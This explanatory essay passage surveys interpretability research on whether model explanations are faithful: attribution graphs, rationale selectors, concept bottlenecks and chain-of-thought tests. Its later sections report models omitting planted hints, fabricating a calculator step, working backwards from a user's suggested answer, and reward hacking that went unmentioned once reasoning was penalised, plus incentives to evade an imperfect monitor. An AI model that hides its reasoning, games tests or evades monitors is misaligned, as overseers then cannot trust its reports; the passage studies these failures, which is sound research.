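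The case shows that a model can do something correctly and confidently describe a method it did not use. One example cannot show how often this happens, or whether training could teach a model to describe its computation accurately. Even a correct description would not have shown that the model can report on its own internals. If the model had carried the 1, it would have produced the same sentence by imitating human text, and the sentence would have been true by coincidence. To test whether a model can report on its internals, researchers need cases where human explanations do not already supply the answer.

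### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues selected these examples from their successes, which also include a graph showing that the model chose a rhyme before writing the line. They report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

Frozen attention patterns are a major reason the method fails. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The original graph showed that the information came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to it. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that the model copied the letter B, but not how it had selected 1945.

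The graphs also include only active features, although an inactive feature can explain an answer. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features that represent being unable to answer a question are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model makes up an answer, researchers need to know why the default features were inactive. They found these features by comparing prompts about the basketball player Michael Jordan with prompts about "Michael Batkin", an unfamiliar name.

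In other cases, error nodes hide the computation. When Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a malware request written with scrambled spelling and capitals, almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from.

Labels can also be too broad. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during", and no single feature was active for all of them. A label such as "say during" therefore covers several narrower features, and grouping them by hand hides the differences.

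### Why changes to the output are the best test

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so researchers have to test its claims in the original model. This is difficult because some tests cannot fail. A cross-layer feature contributes to several layers, so researchers have to change its contribution over a range of layers. Within that range, they hold the MLP outputs at the altered values, so those outputs cannot respond to the change. Any other feature measured there will change just as the graph's direct edges predict, because the experiment leaves no other way for it to change.

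After that range, the original model's MLPs run instead, and the prediction can fail in two ways. Mechanisms missing from the graph may overwhelm the effect, or the graph may show an indirect effect that doesn't exist in the original model. For example, the replacement model may connect two features through a third when the original doesn't.

The output comes after the altered layers, so this artefact does not affect it. Readers can also interpret it without a transcoder or feature labels, because the change from "Austin" to "Sacramento" is visible in the text. Lindsey and colleagues therefore consider changes in the output their most important evidence.

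Output tests also have weaknesses. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed whole groups of features, checked only the direction of the effect, and picked the range of layers where the effect was largest. They also kept attention patterns fixed, although a real change might have altered them. Makelov and colleagues showed with patching that a change can produce the predicted answer through a route the model does not normally use.

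In broader comparisons, Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. When they made the same change in both models, the results one layer later were similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction). The differences grew considerably over further layers, so individual links are more trustworthy than long chains.

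### How a transcoder can invent or skip a step

A transcoder can predict every MLP output correctly while using a different method from the MLP. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained transcoders on a network that replaces each number in a list with its absolute value. When 5% of the training examples were one repeated list, the transcoder learned a special feature for that list. The network had no such feature and processed the list like any other. The transcoder memorised the list because activating one feature for the whole list incurred a smaller sparsity penalty than activating a feature for each number.

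Cross-layer transcoders can also leave out steps. Kat Dearstyne and Kamal Maher showed this in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, using a two-layer network with weights set by hand. The network takes four inputs, a, b, c and d, and outputs "true" if a differs from b and c differs from d. The first layer makes the two comparisons and the second combines them. With enough pressure towards sparsity, the cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. Its first-layer features recognised whole combinations of inputs and wrote the final answer directly.

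Removing the real second-layer neuron breaks the network, so the one-step account is wrong. The sparsity penalty encourages this error because activating another feature increases the penalty more than having an active one write to more layers. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while separate transcoders for each layer had similar numbers throughout. This fits the explanation but is only indirect evidence, since nobody knows the true circuits.

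The same bias could affect the Dallas graph. A transcoder that tends to skip steps could exaggerate the direct link from Dallas to Austin, or create it. The path through Texas is more credible because it appeared despite this bias and the California swap supported it.

### Tracing attention

In July 2025, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) addressed the missing attention circuits. An attention head gives each earlier token a score, which depends on the activation q at the current token and the activation k at the earlier one:

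score = qᵀ W k

W contains the head's weights. If q and k are sums of features, multiplying out this product gives one term for every pair of features, plus terms for biases and reconstruction errors. The largest terms show which pairs made the head attend to that token.

For "Aunt Sally", the relevant heads attended to names in general and, more specifically, to names of aunts or uncles. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the features for such names at "Sally", only within those heads, the model predicted generic names for aunts instead.

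In the multiple-choice question, attention heads attended to the option that activated "correct answer" features. Suppressing these features at B and adding them at A or C shifted the model's choice toward that option. The researchers could not determine how the model recognised 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid the inputs that came from other words.

To identify which heads carried each edge, Kamath and colleagues used SAEs on the residual stream instead of transcoders, so effects passing through an MLP were no longer linear. How much a head attends to one word also depends on its scores for the other words, and the method does not automatically show why the head did not attend to them.

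Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) used attention tracing to study wrong answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 questions in a two-option test correctly, but only 48.1% when each question followed a statement that the user intended harm. In most of the altered prompts, the "correct answer" features were still more active on the right option, but a feature associated with refusing and offering an alternative reduced attention to that option. Suppressing this one feature raised accuracy to 93%. The results are preliminary, but they indicate that the model usually still distinguished the right option when it chose the wrong one, which its answers alone could not show.

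The research group OpenMOSS includes attention in the graph by replacing attention layers, as well as MLPs, with sparse features. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model internals, can generate these graphs for Qwen3-1.7B.

### Replications and graphs made of neurons

Several groups have rebuilt the method for open models. According to the joint review that Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath introduce, these versions reproduced many of the original findings, although the behaviours were often simpler because the models were smaller. The review calls the graphs "execution traces". A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but researchers have to compare many prompts to learn how it adds numbers in general.

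Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested the method on a task that researchers had already partly explained. GPT-2 small has to complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Some of the 589,824 features in Goodfire's transcoder promote larger numbers. But unlike the neurons in the earlier explanation, some of these features promoted nearly the same years regardless of the starting year. One could promote 62 even when the starting year ended in 90. Goodfire had selected the features from a single prompt, and they may work correctly only in combination.

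Newer transcoders capture somewhat more of the computation. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) lets the number of active features vary between layers. On 100 prompts, this increased the share of influence that runs entirely through features by 0.04 compared with a version that fixes the number per layer. Researchers have also built graphs for other kinds of model. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) does this for a model that processes both images and text, and *DifFRACT* (2026) does it for an image generator. *Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders* (Tsui, Talreja and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach to models of proteins.

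Arora and colleagues traced the Dallas question through the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, without a transcoder, and found 257 with a large effect on the answer. They picked 23 with clear descriptions, and the diagram leaves out the other 234. The 23 fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had used for Claude, but Arora and colleagues knew those groups in advance, so the steering tests are better evidence than the resemblance. In those tests, changing the activations of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer, and suppressing the Texas group made the model name other state capitals. In most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single neuron was enough to make the model name the state instead of its capital.

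## Training classifiers to give reasons with their answers

Claude 3.5 Haiku described a method of addition it had not used, but nobody had trained it to describe its methods accurately. Researchers began training classifiers to give a reason with each answer well before such models existed. What the reason reveals about the classifier depends on what the training loss rewards and on whether the classifier computes its answer from the reason or produces the two in parallel.

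### Selecting a few words

The simplest kind of reason is an extract from the input. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, built a system of two networks that predicts the ratings in beer reviews. The first network, the selector, reads the whole review and sets zₜ to 1 for each word it keeps and 0 for each word it drops. The second, the predictor, receives only the words that were kept and estimates the rating from them. These words are the explanation, or rationale, so the explanation comes before the answer. Nobody shows the selector which words to keep. The two networks learn together by minimising

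loss = (predicted rating − true rating)² + λ₁ Σ zₜ + λ₂ Σ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

The λ₁ term penalizes length, and the λ₂ term penalizes fragmentation by counting every switch between keeping and dropping words. With λ₁ = 0.0003 and λ₂ = 0.0006, which Lei and colleagues included among their settings, the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" receives a penalty of 0.0018 for its six words and 0.0012 for its two switches, or 0.003 in total. The penalty for six isolated words would be 0.009. There are too many possible selections to try them all, so training relies on random samples, and *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020) notes that this can make weight updates erratic.

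Lei and colleagues tested the system on about 1,000 reviews in which people had marked what each sentence was about. When the system predicted the rating for appearance, it kept 14% of the words, and 96% of those came from sentences about appearance. That share was 95% for smell and 80% for palate. A model that chose words by their attention weights reached 81%, 88% and 65%.

### How a selection can carry the answer

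The rationale may be unfaithful even though the predictor receives only the selected words, because the selector processes the whole review and can encode the rating in its choice of words. For example, it could predict the rating itself, then keep only the word "the" if the review is favourable and only the word "a" if it is not. The predictor can learn this code in training. The rating will be accurate and the penalties tiny, but a reader who sees "the" highlighted learns nothing about the beer.

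In *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021), Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues proved that training can favour such codes. If the input fully determines the label and has at least as many parts as there are labels, the best solution under a typical loss of this kind keeps at most one part of each input. They demonstrated the problem with L2X, which also trains a selector and a predictor together. L2X kept one pixel from each image of a handwritten digit and still identified 96.0% of the digits, compared with 97.8% for a network that was given every pixel.

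To expose the code, they trained a separate evaluator on images with randomly chosen pixels hidden, so that the choice of pixels carried no information about the digit. The evaluator was right only 11.4% of the time when given L2X's single pixels, about as often as guessing. The exact figure means little because the evaluator had hardly ever seen so few pixels in training, but nobody could recognise a digit from one pixel. An evaluator trained on L2X's own selections would have learned the code too, so it would not have revealed the problem.

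A selector can also leave out a part of the input that determines which other parts matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. If it is abnormal, a doctor may need a heart scan to judge the patient's risk, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector could show the predictor the scan in the first case and the X-ray in the second. The predictor could then infer the troponin result from which image it received, and the explanation would omit troponin.

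Their remedy is to train the predictor on random selections, so it cannot learn a code. This lowered accuracy on the digits to 93.8%, but the separate evaluator was then right 86.7% of the time. Lei and colleagues trained their two networks together, so their selector could also have learned a code. The selector's high precision makes a crude code like "the" and "a" unlikely, but the precision test only checked whether the selected words came from the right sentences.

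### Reasons copied from people

Highlighted words are not enough when the reason involves a step that the text leaves out. Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) therefore collected explanations in ordinary sentences for *e-SNLI*. They started from a dataset of about 570,000 sentence pairs, each labeled by whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither (neutral). In one pair, the first sentence describes a dark-haired woman standing behind a child on a swing, and the second describes a young mother playing with her daughter. The label is neutral, and the annotator wrote, "Child does not imply daughter and woman does not imply mother."

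Their first model encodes both sentences as one list of numbers. A classifier predicts the label from this list, and a text generator then writes an explanation from the same list and the predicted label. The loss is

loss = α · (label error) + (1 − α) · (text error)

The text error is low when the model gives a high probability to each word of the annotator's explanation. The best results came from α = 0.6.

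This loss rewards plausible explanations. The annotators saw the sentences and the correct label but knew nothing about the classifier, so their explanations are the same however it works. Words such as "nobody" are common in the contradictory pairs, and a network given only the second sentence can get 67% of the labels right from such clues. A classifier could therefore answer "contradiction" because of the word "nobody" while the generator writes a sensible comparison of the two sentences, and the loss would penalise neither.

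The explanations barely changed accuracy, which was 83.96% with them and 84.01% without. Camburu and colleagues graded the explanations for 80 correct answers, and only 35% of the explanations were correct. They then reversed the order. One network wrote an explanation, and another predicted the label from that text alone. Accuracy fell to about 82%, but up to 64% of the explanations were correct. They concluded that correct answers from this version deserve more trust.

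That may be too generous, because an explanation's wording can reveal the label, much as a selector's choice of words can. For neutral pairs, some annotators wrote "Just because [first sentence] doesn't mean [second sentence]." Camburu and colleagues replaced such formulaic explanations, which made up 11% of the dataset, but a network given only the human explanations could still identify 97% of the labels. The network that writes the explanation may therefore choose a label first and then produce text that fits it.

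### Do the label and the reason depend on the same words?

In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (2020), Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith looked for evidence that a label and its explanation come from related computations. They trained T5, a language model from Google, to write both in a single output, and tested it on e-SNLI and two versions of a quiz about everyday knowledge. They measured the quality of the explanations by how much reading them improved another model's accuracy.

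In one test, researchers added random noise to the input embeddings. The labels and explanations deteriorated together. If only one had deteriorated, the two could hardly have been closely connected. On one version of the quiz, both held up until the variance of the noise reached 15 and had collapsed by 20.

The other test used gradients to find the words that mattered most for the label. When Wiegreffe and colleagues hid those words and retrained the model, its explanations became worse than when they hid random words. Hiding the words that mattered most for the explanation also made the labels less accurate.

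They describe both results as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. The first test is weak because enough noise in the input will disrupt any output that depends on it. The second is better, but the bank's model, whose classifier used only the postcode, could pass it. If the model's text generator also used the postcode to decide when to give low income as the reason, both outputs would depend on the same input and the explanation would still be false.

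Requiring the model to answer from the explanation alone would tie its answer more closely to the explanation, but would lower accuracy on some tasks. Given explanations that people had written to be read alongside the quiz questions, a model that could not see the question chose the right answer 85% of the time on one version of the quiz and 69% on the other. When it could also see the question, it reached 90% and 81%.

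### Answering from named concepts

A concept bottleneck is a layer in which each number stands for a concept chosen in advance. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, split a classifier into two parts. The first, g, predicts the concepts from the input, and the second, f, predicts the answer from those concepts alone. The joint version of their training minimises

loss = error(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σⱼ error(gⱼ(x), cⱼ)

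where y is the correct answer, cⱼ is the correct value of concept j, and λ sets how much the concepts matter. In the sequential version, g learns the concepts first and f then learns from its predictions. In the independent version, f learns from the correct concepts and only receives g's predictions once training is over.

One of their tasks was to grade the severity of arthritis in knee X-rays from ten features that radiologists use. In a simplified version with two features, f might be

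severity = 0.5 × (bone spurs) + 0.4 × (narrowing of the joint)

If g gives an X-ray 3 for bone spurs and 1 for narrowing, the severity is 1.9. A radiologist who sees that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image can change the 3 to 0, and the severity drops to 0.4. The calculation also shows how much the spur contributed to the severity. When Koh and colleagues replaced two of the ten predicted values with the radiologists' own, the typical error fell from more than 0.4 to about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 3.

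Their other task was to identify 200 species of bird from 112 attributes, such as wing colour. The table compares the bottlenecks with an ordinary network and with one that predicts the concepts as a separate output.

| Model | Typical error, X-ray grade | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| No concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
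| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Concepts as a separate output | 0.425 | 16.2% |

The bottleneck made the X-ray grades slightly more accurate but the bird identifications less accurate. The network with separate concepts was the most accurate on birds, but correcting its concepts would not change its answer, because it does not compute the answer from them.

The bottlenecks did have an advantage when the backgrounds changed. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own type of background for training and shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misidentified 63% of the birds and the joint bottleneck 48%. Many species share a wing colour, so each colour appeared against many backgrounds in training, which made g less likely to confuse colour with background.

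### Leakage

In one of the X-ray models, correcting the concepts made the grades slightly worse. Koh and colleagues had set λ to 0.01, so training put little weight on the concepts, and the model's scores no longer matched the features they were named after. Even a score that closely matches its concept can carry extra information, a problem called leakage.

Suppose patients at one clinic tend to have worse arthritis, and g can recognise that clinic's X-rays. Then g could score a moderate bone spur as 2.02 for this clinic and 1.98 for all others. The squared error on the concept is only 0.0004, but f can learn to raise the grade whenever the score is slightly above 2. A radiologist would read both scores as 2 and not know that the clinic had affected the grade.

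*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) describes an extreme case in which a model had to decide whether handwritten digits were odd or even using only the concepts "4" and "5". The data contained no 4s or 5s, so the true concept labels were useless, yet the model did better with exact concept scores than with scores rounded to yes or no. This is probably because some digits look more like a 4 or a 5 than others do, so small differences in the scores help to identify them.

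In the language of information theory, a concept leaks if its predicted score gives more information about the answer than its true value does. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) writes this as

I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)

where Ĉᵢ is the predicted score, Cᵢ the true concept, Y the answer, and I the amount of information one gives about the other. A score may also reveal too much about other concepts. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) turned both kinds of leakage into measures and compared pairs of models with similar accuracy. The models that leaked more responded worse to corrections, as one would expect, since a corrected score no longer contains the extra information that f learned to use.

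A low leakage score does not prove that a bottleneck works. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a score of 0.0523 for a standard bottleneck and 0.0017 for a design called ECBM. ECBM scored so low because it predicts the answer from the image without using its concepts.

Rounding every score to yes or no removes small differences, such as the one between 1.98 and 2.02. *Promises and Pitfalls* warns that leakage may remain. A model with many concepts could use errors in a few irrelevant ones to encode other information. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, instead penalize any information in a score that does not concern its concept. *In Defense of Information Leakage* replies that leakage need not make a model harder to interpret or correct. When the list of concepts is incomplete, removing all other information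 can make the answers much less accurate. This is a good reason to tolerate leakage in a practical tool, but the listed concepts are then only part of the explanation.

### Concept bottlenecks in language models

Language models need far more concepts than people can label by hand. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024), Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues had ChatGPT list concepts for each class in a text-classification task, then used a second model to score how closely each text matched each concept. A bottleneck model trained on these scores was 0.9 to 5 percentage points less accurate than an ordinary classifier on four datasets. *CLMN* (2025) reports that such losses are common and attributes them to information the bottleneck doesn't capture.

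Sun and colleagues reduced the gap to less than 0.6 points by correcting the targets. If ChatGPT had listed a concept under one class and the text belonged to another, they set the concept's target to zero. For example, if "slow service" is on the list for negative reviews, a favourable review that complains about slow service gets a target of zero for that concept. The concept's score therefore partly measures whether the whole review is negative, and some of the accuracy may come from including the correct class in the concept targets.

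In 2026 the company Guide Labs extended the approach to a general language model with 8 billion parameters, Steerling-8B. As Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) explain in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the model splits the final activation h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

Here k is a weighted sum of directions for more than 33,000 named concepts, u is a similar sum for many more unnamed ones, and ε is the remainder. The score of each possible next token is then exactly the sum of the three parts' contributions, and a user can strengthen or weaken a concept by changing its weight.

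This bottleneck is much looser than the one for X-rays. Because ε is defined as the remainder, the three parts always add up to h, and no information is lost. Training sometimes removes ε to discourage the model from relying on it, but only k's contribution is named. Madsen and colleagues accept that a concept labelled "sports" could carry information about gender. The calculation would still correctly predict the effect of changing that concept, but the concept's label would be incomplete.

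Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training. That comparison doesn't separate the effect of the concepts from the effect of less training. In controlled experiments on smaller models, Madsen and colleagues found that the concepts reduced performance slightly and that the reduction did not grow with scale.

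### On the way to the answer, or beside it

If a model must compute its answer from an explanation, the last step can use only the information in that explanation. The X-ray grade, for example, depends only on the ten scores. A model can also produce an explanation alongside its answer without using it to compute the answer, as the bird network with separate concepts shows. Such an explanation may still be accurate, but only further tests can establish that.

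Even a perfect bottleneck leaves the earlier steps unexplained. In the X-ray model, g is a deep image network, and the concepts do not show how it recognises a bone spur or whether it relies on a mark left by the scanner. In Steerling-8B, the concept module has only 4% of the parameters, and most of the rest come before it. Researchers would have to reverse-engineer these earlier steps to explain them. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) adds bottlenecks at several layers of a text classifier, which exposes more of the computation. However, the model learns these concepts itself, so someone still has to work out what they mean.

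### Rudin's case for interpretable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should not depend on black boxes with separate explanations. Unless an explanation matches the black box perfectly, in which case it could replace the black box, it is wrong in some cases, and the person affected can't tell which. She recommended models that people can read directly, and argued that these are often just as accurate when the inputs are already meaningful, like the entries in a loan application. The bank's rule, s = 2 − 3p, is such a model. Anyone who saw it would know that the postcode decided every case, whatever explanation a text generator gave.

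The opposing view is older. In *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) agreed that readable models are preferable when equally accurate, but thought that allowing only such models was a severe limitation. In *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2016) observed that the most accurate models for large modern datasets are often hard for even experts to interpret.

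The two sides are partly discussing different tasks. Rudin's argument is convincing for loan applications, where a short formula can use the entries directly. No one knows a short formula that identifies a bird from its pixels or continues a conversation. Concept bottlenecks provide a readable formula for the last step of such tasks. They didn't reduce accuracy on the X-rays, but they reduced it by a few percentage points on the birds.

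## Written reasoning as an explanation

Language models can show intermediate steps by writing out their reasoning before the answer, without a list of concepts chosen in advance. This written reasoning is called a chain of thought. Most leading models now produce one, sometimes thousands of words long, and developers read it to find out how the model reached its answer.

A chain of thought can affect the answer, unlike an explanation written afterwards. A transformer makes one pass through its layers for each token it writes, and within a pass a result from the last layer cannot go back to the first. The model can make the result available to the first layer by writing it down, because the next pass starts from all the text so far, including the model's own.

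Suppose a model multiplying 47 by 36 writes "47 × 30 = 1,410" and "47 × 6 = 282", then reads both numbers from its own text and adds them. If someone changed 282 to 292, it would answer 1,702 instead of 1,692. A model that had already worked out the product internally, and wrote the steps only because people usually do, would still answer 1,692.

Either is possible because the model also has the question when it answers. If x is the question, c the chain of thought and y the answer, the model draws c from p(c | x) and then y from p(y | x, c). This last step receives x as well as c, unlike the last step of a concept bottleneck, so the answer can depend on things that are not in c. The text may also leave out how the model did each step. For example, "47 × 6 = 282" gives a result, but the network may have computed it by an unfamiliar method, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it added 36 and 59.

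### What reinforcement learning rewards

Models first learn to write reasoning by imitating human text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training makes the successful attempts more likely. For mathematics and similar tasks, the reward R usually depends only on the final answer. In a simple version, each attempt changes the weights in the direction

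(R − b) ∇[log p(c | x) + log p(y | x, c)]

where b is the average reward and ∇ gives the change in the weights that most quickly raises the quantity in brackets. If half the attempts succeed, b is 0.5. A correct answer (R = 1) then makes every word of the reasoning before it more likely, including words that did not help.

This formula doesn't compare the reasoning with the activations. Suppose a quiz page contains the answer by mistake. In one attempt the model writes that it is copying the answer, and in another it copies the answer and invents a derivation. Both attempts receive the same reward, so training reinforces both. Training favours reasoning that helps the model find correct answers, and because the model learned from human writing, helpful reasoning will probably be readable. But training doesn't favour mentioning an influence unless doing so improves the answer.

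The reward may sometimes favour misleading reasoning. In *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, Baum (2026) analyses an agent that earns a reward for completing its mission and receives a penalty if an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Suppose the agent earns 10 by breaking the rule and 4 by keeping it, the penalty is 20, and the monitor catches one violation in five. Breaking the rule then earns 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 6 on average, so training favours it. Baum argues that a similar incentive can favour motivated reasoning, even if the reward does not directly evaluate the reasoning. Because this argument concerns only incentives, experiments are needed to establish how often real models reason this way.

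### Planted hints

Researchers usually test written reasoning by adding something to the prompt that is likely to change the answer, then checking whether the reasoning mentions it. This is like changing the postcode in the loan example, because the researchers know what caused the answer to change.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) added biases to prompts for GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 on 13 kinds of reasoning task and checked whether the models' explanations mentioned them. In one version, the user suggested an answer. In another, the correct option was always (A) in the worked examples before the question. These biases lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. Of the 426 explanations they read that supported a biased answer, only one mentioned the bias.

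Instead, the model changed its explanations to fit its answers. One question asked whether the sentence "Wayne Rooney shot from outside the eighteen" was plausible. Without the bias, the model explained that Rooney is a footballer and that shooting from outside the 18-yard box is part of football. When the earlier answers were all (A), which here meant "implausible", it wrote that "the eighteen" probably belonged to another sport. Someone who saw only the second explanation might take it for an honest mistake about football.

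Those models had not had the long reinforcement learning that produced later reasoning models. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) therefore tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They used six kinds of hint, such as a professor's opinion, an answer hidden in the question's metadata, and a message saying that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. They kept the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer, corrected for switches expected by chance, and measured how often the reasoning acknowledged the hint. Claude acknowledged it 25% of the time and R1 39%.

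Claude's reasoning averaged about 2,060 tokens when it left out the hint and 1,440 when it mentioned it, so brevity alone doesn't explain the omissions. Both models were also less likely to acknowledge hints on graduate-level science questions than on easier ones. Because harder questions tend to need longer reasoning, this may explain part of the difference in length.

Chen and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers on difficult problems. The model acknowledged hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of test questions and 20% on the other. They then trained a model in six settings where a hint pointed to a wrong answer, and rewarded it for choosing that answer. The model learned to exploit the hint on more than 99% of prompts, yet in five of the six settings it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. The training neither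 penalised nor rewarded mentioning the hint, so the low rate is what the update rule would suggest.

These tests can prove that an explanation is incomplete but not that it is complete. A model that acknowledges the professor's opinion may still leave out other influences that nobody planted.

### Cutting and corrupting the text

Hints test whether the reasoning mentions a known influence. To find out whether the answer depends on the reasoning, researchers have to change the reasoning. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this with a 175-billion-parameter model from Anthropic on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They made four kinds of change:

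- They cut the reasoning off partway and asked for the answer immediately.
- They inserted a mistake into one step and let the model continue from there.
- They replaced the reasoning with a row of dots of similar length.
- They reworded the reasoning without changing its meaning.

The results differed greatly between tasks. On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, using a chain of thought changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time. On three sets of mostly elementary science questions, it changed the answer less than 10% of the time. Larger models also tended to depend less on their reasoning than smaller ones on the same task, presumably because they could answer more of the questions without it.

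The tests with dots and rewording address the objection, also raised about word selectors and concept scores, that an explanation can carry hidden information. If a chain of thought helped only by giving the model more tokens to compute with, dots should have improved accuracy too, but they did not. If the model had hidden a code in its exact wording, rewording should have lowered accuracy, but it did not. This is good evidence that the 2023 model used the meaning of what it wrote, though we can infer little from it about models trained much more heavily since.

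An unchanged answer does not prove that the model ignored its written steps. A language model might use them in an ordinary run but manage without them when someone deletes them, much as the backup heads in GPT-2 small took over from the name movers. A changed answer shows that the model used the text, but the text could still omit the influence that made the model write it, so the biased explanation about Rooney might pass all of these tests.

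### The same step by different routes

Lindsey and colleagues also used attribution graphs to examine individual steps of Claude 3.5 Haiku's written reasoning. They asked the model to calculate floor(5 × √0.64), where "floor" means rounding down to a whole number. The model wrote that the square root was 0.8, and the graph showed that it used the square root of 64 to get this answer, so the written step was faithful, at least at this level of detail.

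The next test replaced the square root with cos(23423), which the model could not work out internally. It gave a value anyway and wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none. The graph contained no sign of a real calculation, but this alone doesn't prove that the model guessed, because a graph can miss parts of a computation.

In a third version, the user said they had worked the cosine problem out by hand and got 4. The graph now showed the model working backwards from the suggested answer. Features for the 4 and for the upcoming multiplication by 5 led to an intermediate value of 0.8, which is 4 divided by 5. The model wrote 0.8 as the value of the cosine, then multiplied it by 5 to get 4. With the angle in radians, the cosine is about 0.755, so the product is about 3.78, which rounds down to 3.

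The square-root answer and the third answer contain almost the same written steps. Both give a value of 0.8 and multiply it by 5 to get 4. A reader could find the error by checking the cosine with a calculator, but could not tell from the text that the suggested answer had caused it. Cutting or corrupting the text might not reveal the cause either, because those edits test whether the written steps affect the final answer, and the model may well use the 0.8 to calculate the 4.

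These three hand-picked examples come from one small model, so they cannot show how often models work backwards. But they confirm that the behaviour Turpin and colleagues inferred from models' outputs can have a traceable mechanism inside the network.

### When a model has to write its reasoning down

All these hints were easy to use. A model can adopt a professor's answer in a single pass, without writing anything about it. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, argued in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (August 2025) that this makes the results look worse for monitoring than they are. Dangerous behaviour will often require planning or calculation, and a model that can't do this internally has to do it in its written reasoning.

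METR repeated the hint experiments with clues of varying difficulty. Some of the harder clues required a calculation. For example, the models might have to find the remainder when 7,438 is divided by 5, then take some further steps to get the number of the correct option. When the models used a clue that was too complicated to use without written reasoning, they almost always mentioned it. When they did not mention a simple clue, a second model could usually still tell from their reasoning that the clue had affected the answer.

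This can be reconciled with Chen and colleagues' finding that models acknowledged hints less often on harder questions, because they made the questions harder but left the hints just as easy to use. A difficult question gives a model more reason to rely on a simple hint, whereas METR's difficult clues forced the model to write out how it was using them.

METR's argument supports reading a model's reasoning to catch complicated misbehaviour. It gives much less support to treating the reasoning as a full explanation, because small influences, such as a prejudice or a tendency to agree with the user, can affect an answer without any written reasoning. The argument also depends on how much a model can do without writing and on whether training discourages it from writing down what it is doing. Both can change, and there is evidence from 2026 on each.

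### A penalty on what the model writes

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a case where training put pressure on the written reasoning itself. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts were reward hacks, solutions that earn a high score without doing the task as intended, such as changing a test so that faulty code passes.

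During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google compared this with a similar run in which the process that set the reward no longer had access to the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, so the penalty is the most likely cause of the drop in the first.

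The 61% figure exaggerates how far open hacking fell. If the number of hacks rose by 26%, as the signs of hacking did, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Silent hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, and openly mentioned ones would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. The model may have used fewer hacking terms in each piece of reasoning, or stopped using them where no hack followed. A developer who counted suspicious words would have concluded that hacking had become much rarer, when it had probably become more common.

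This is one small run, but it fits the update rule given earlier. Once a penalty depends on c as well as y, a model can avoid it by changing what it does or what it writes, and changing the text may be easier.

### Measuring whether a monitor can use the reasoning

A developer may not need the reasoning to be a complete explanation if a reader can use it to detect particular kinds of behaviour. OpenAI calls this property monitorability. In the tests in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first model did, such as whether it tried to cheat on a coding task. A separate grader supplies the correct answer. Depending on the test, the monitor sees only the reasoning, only the actions and outputs, or everything.

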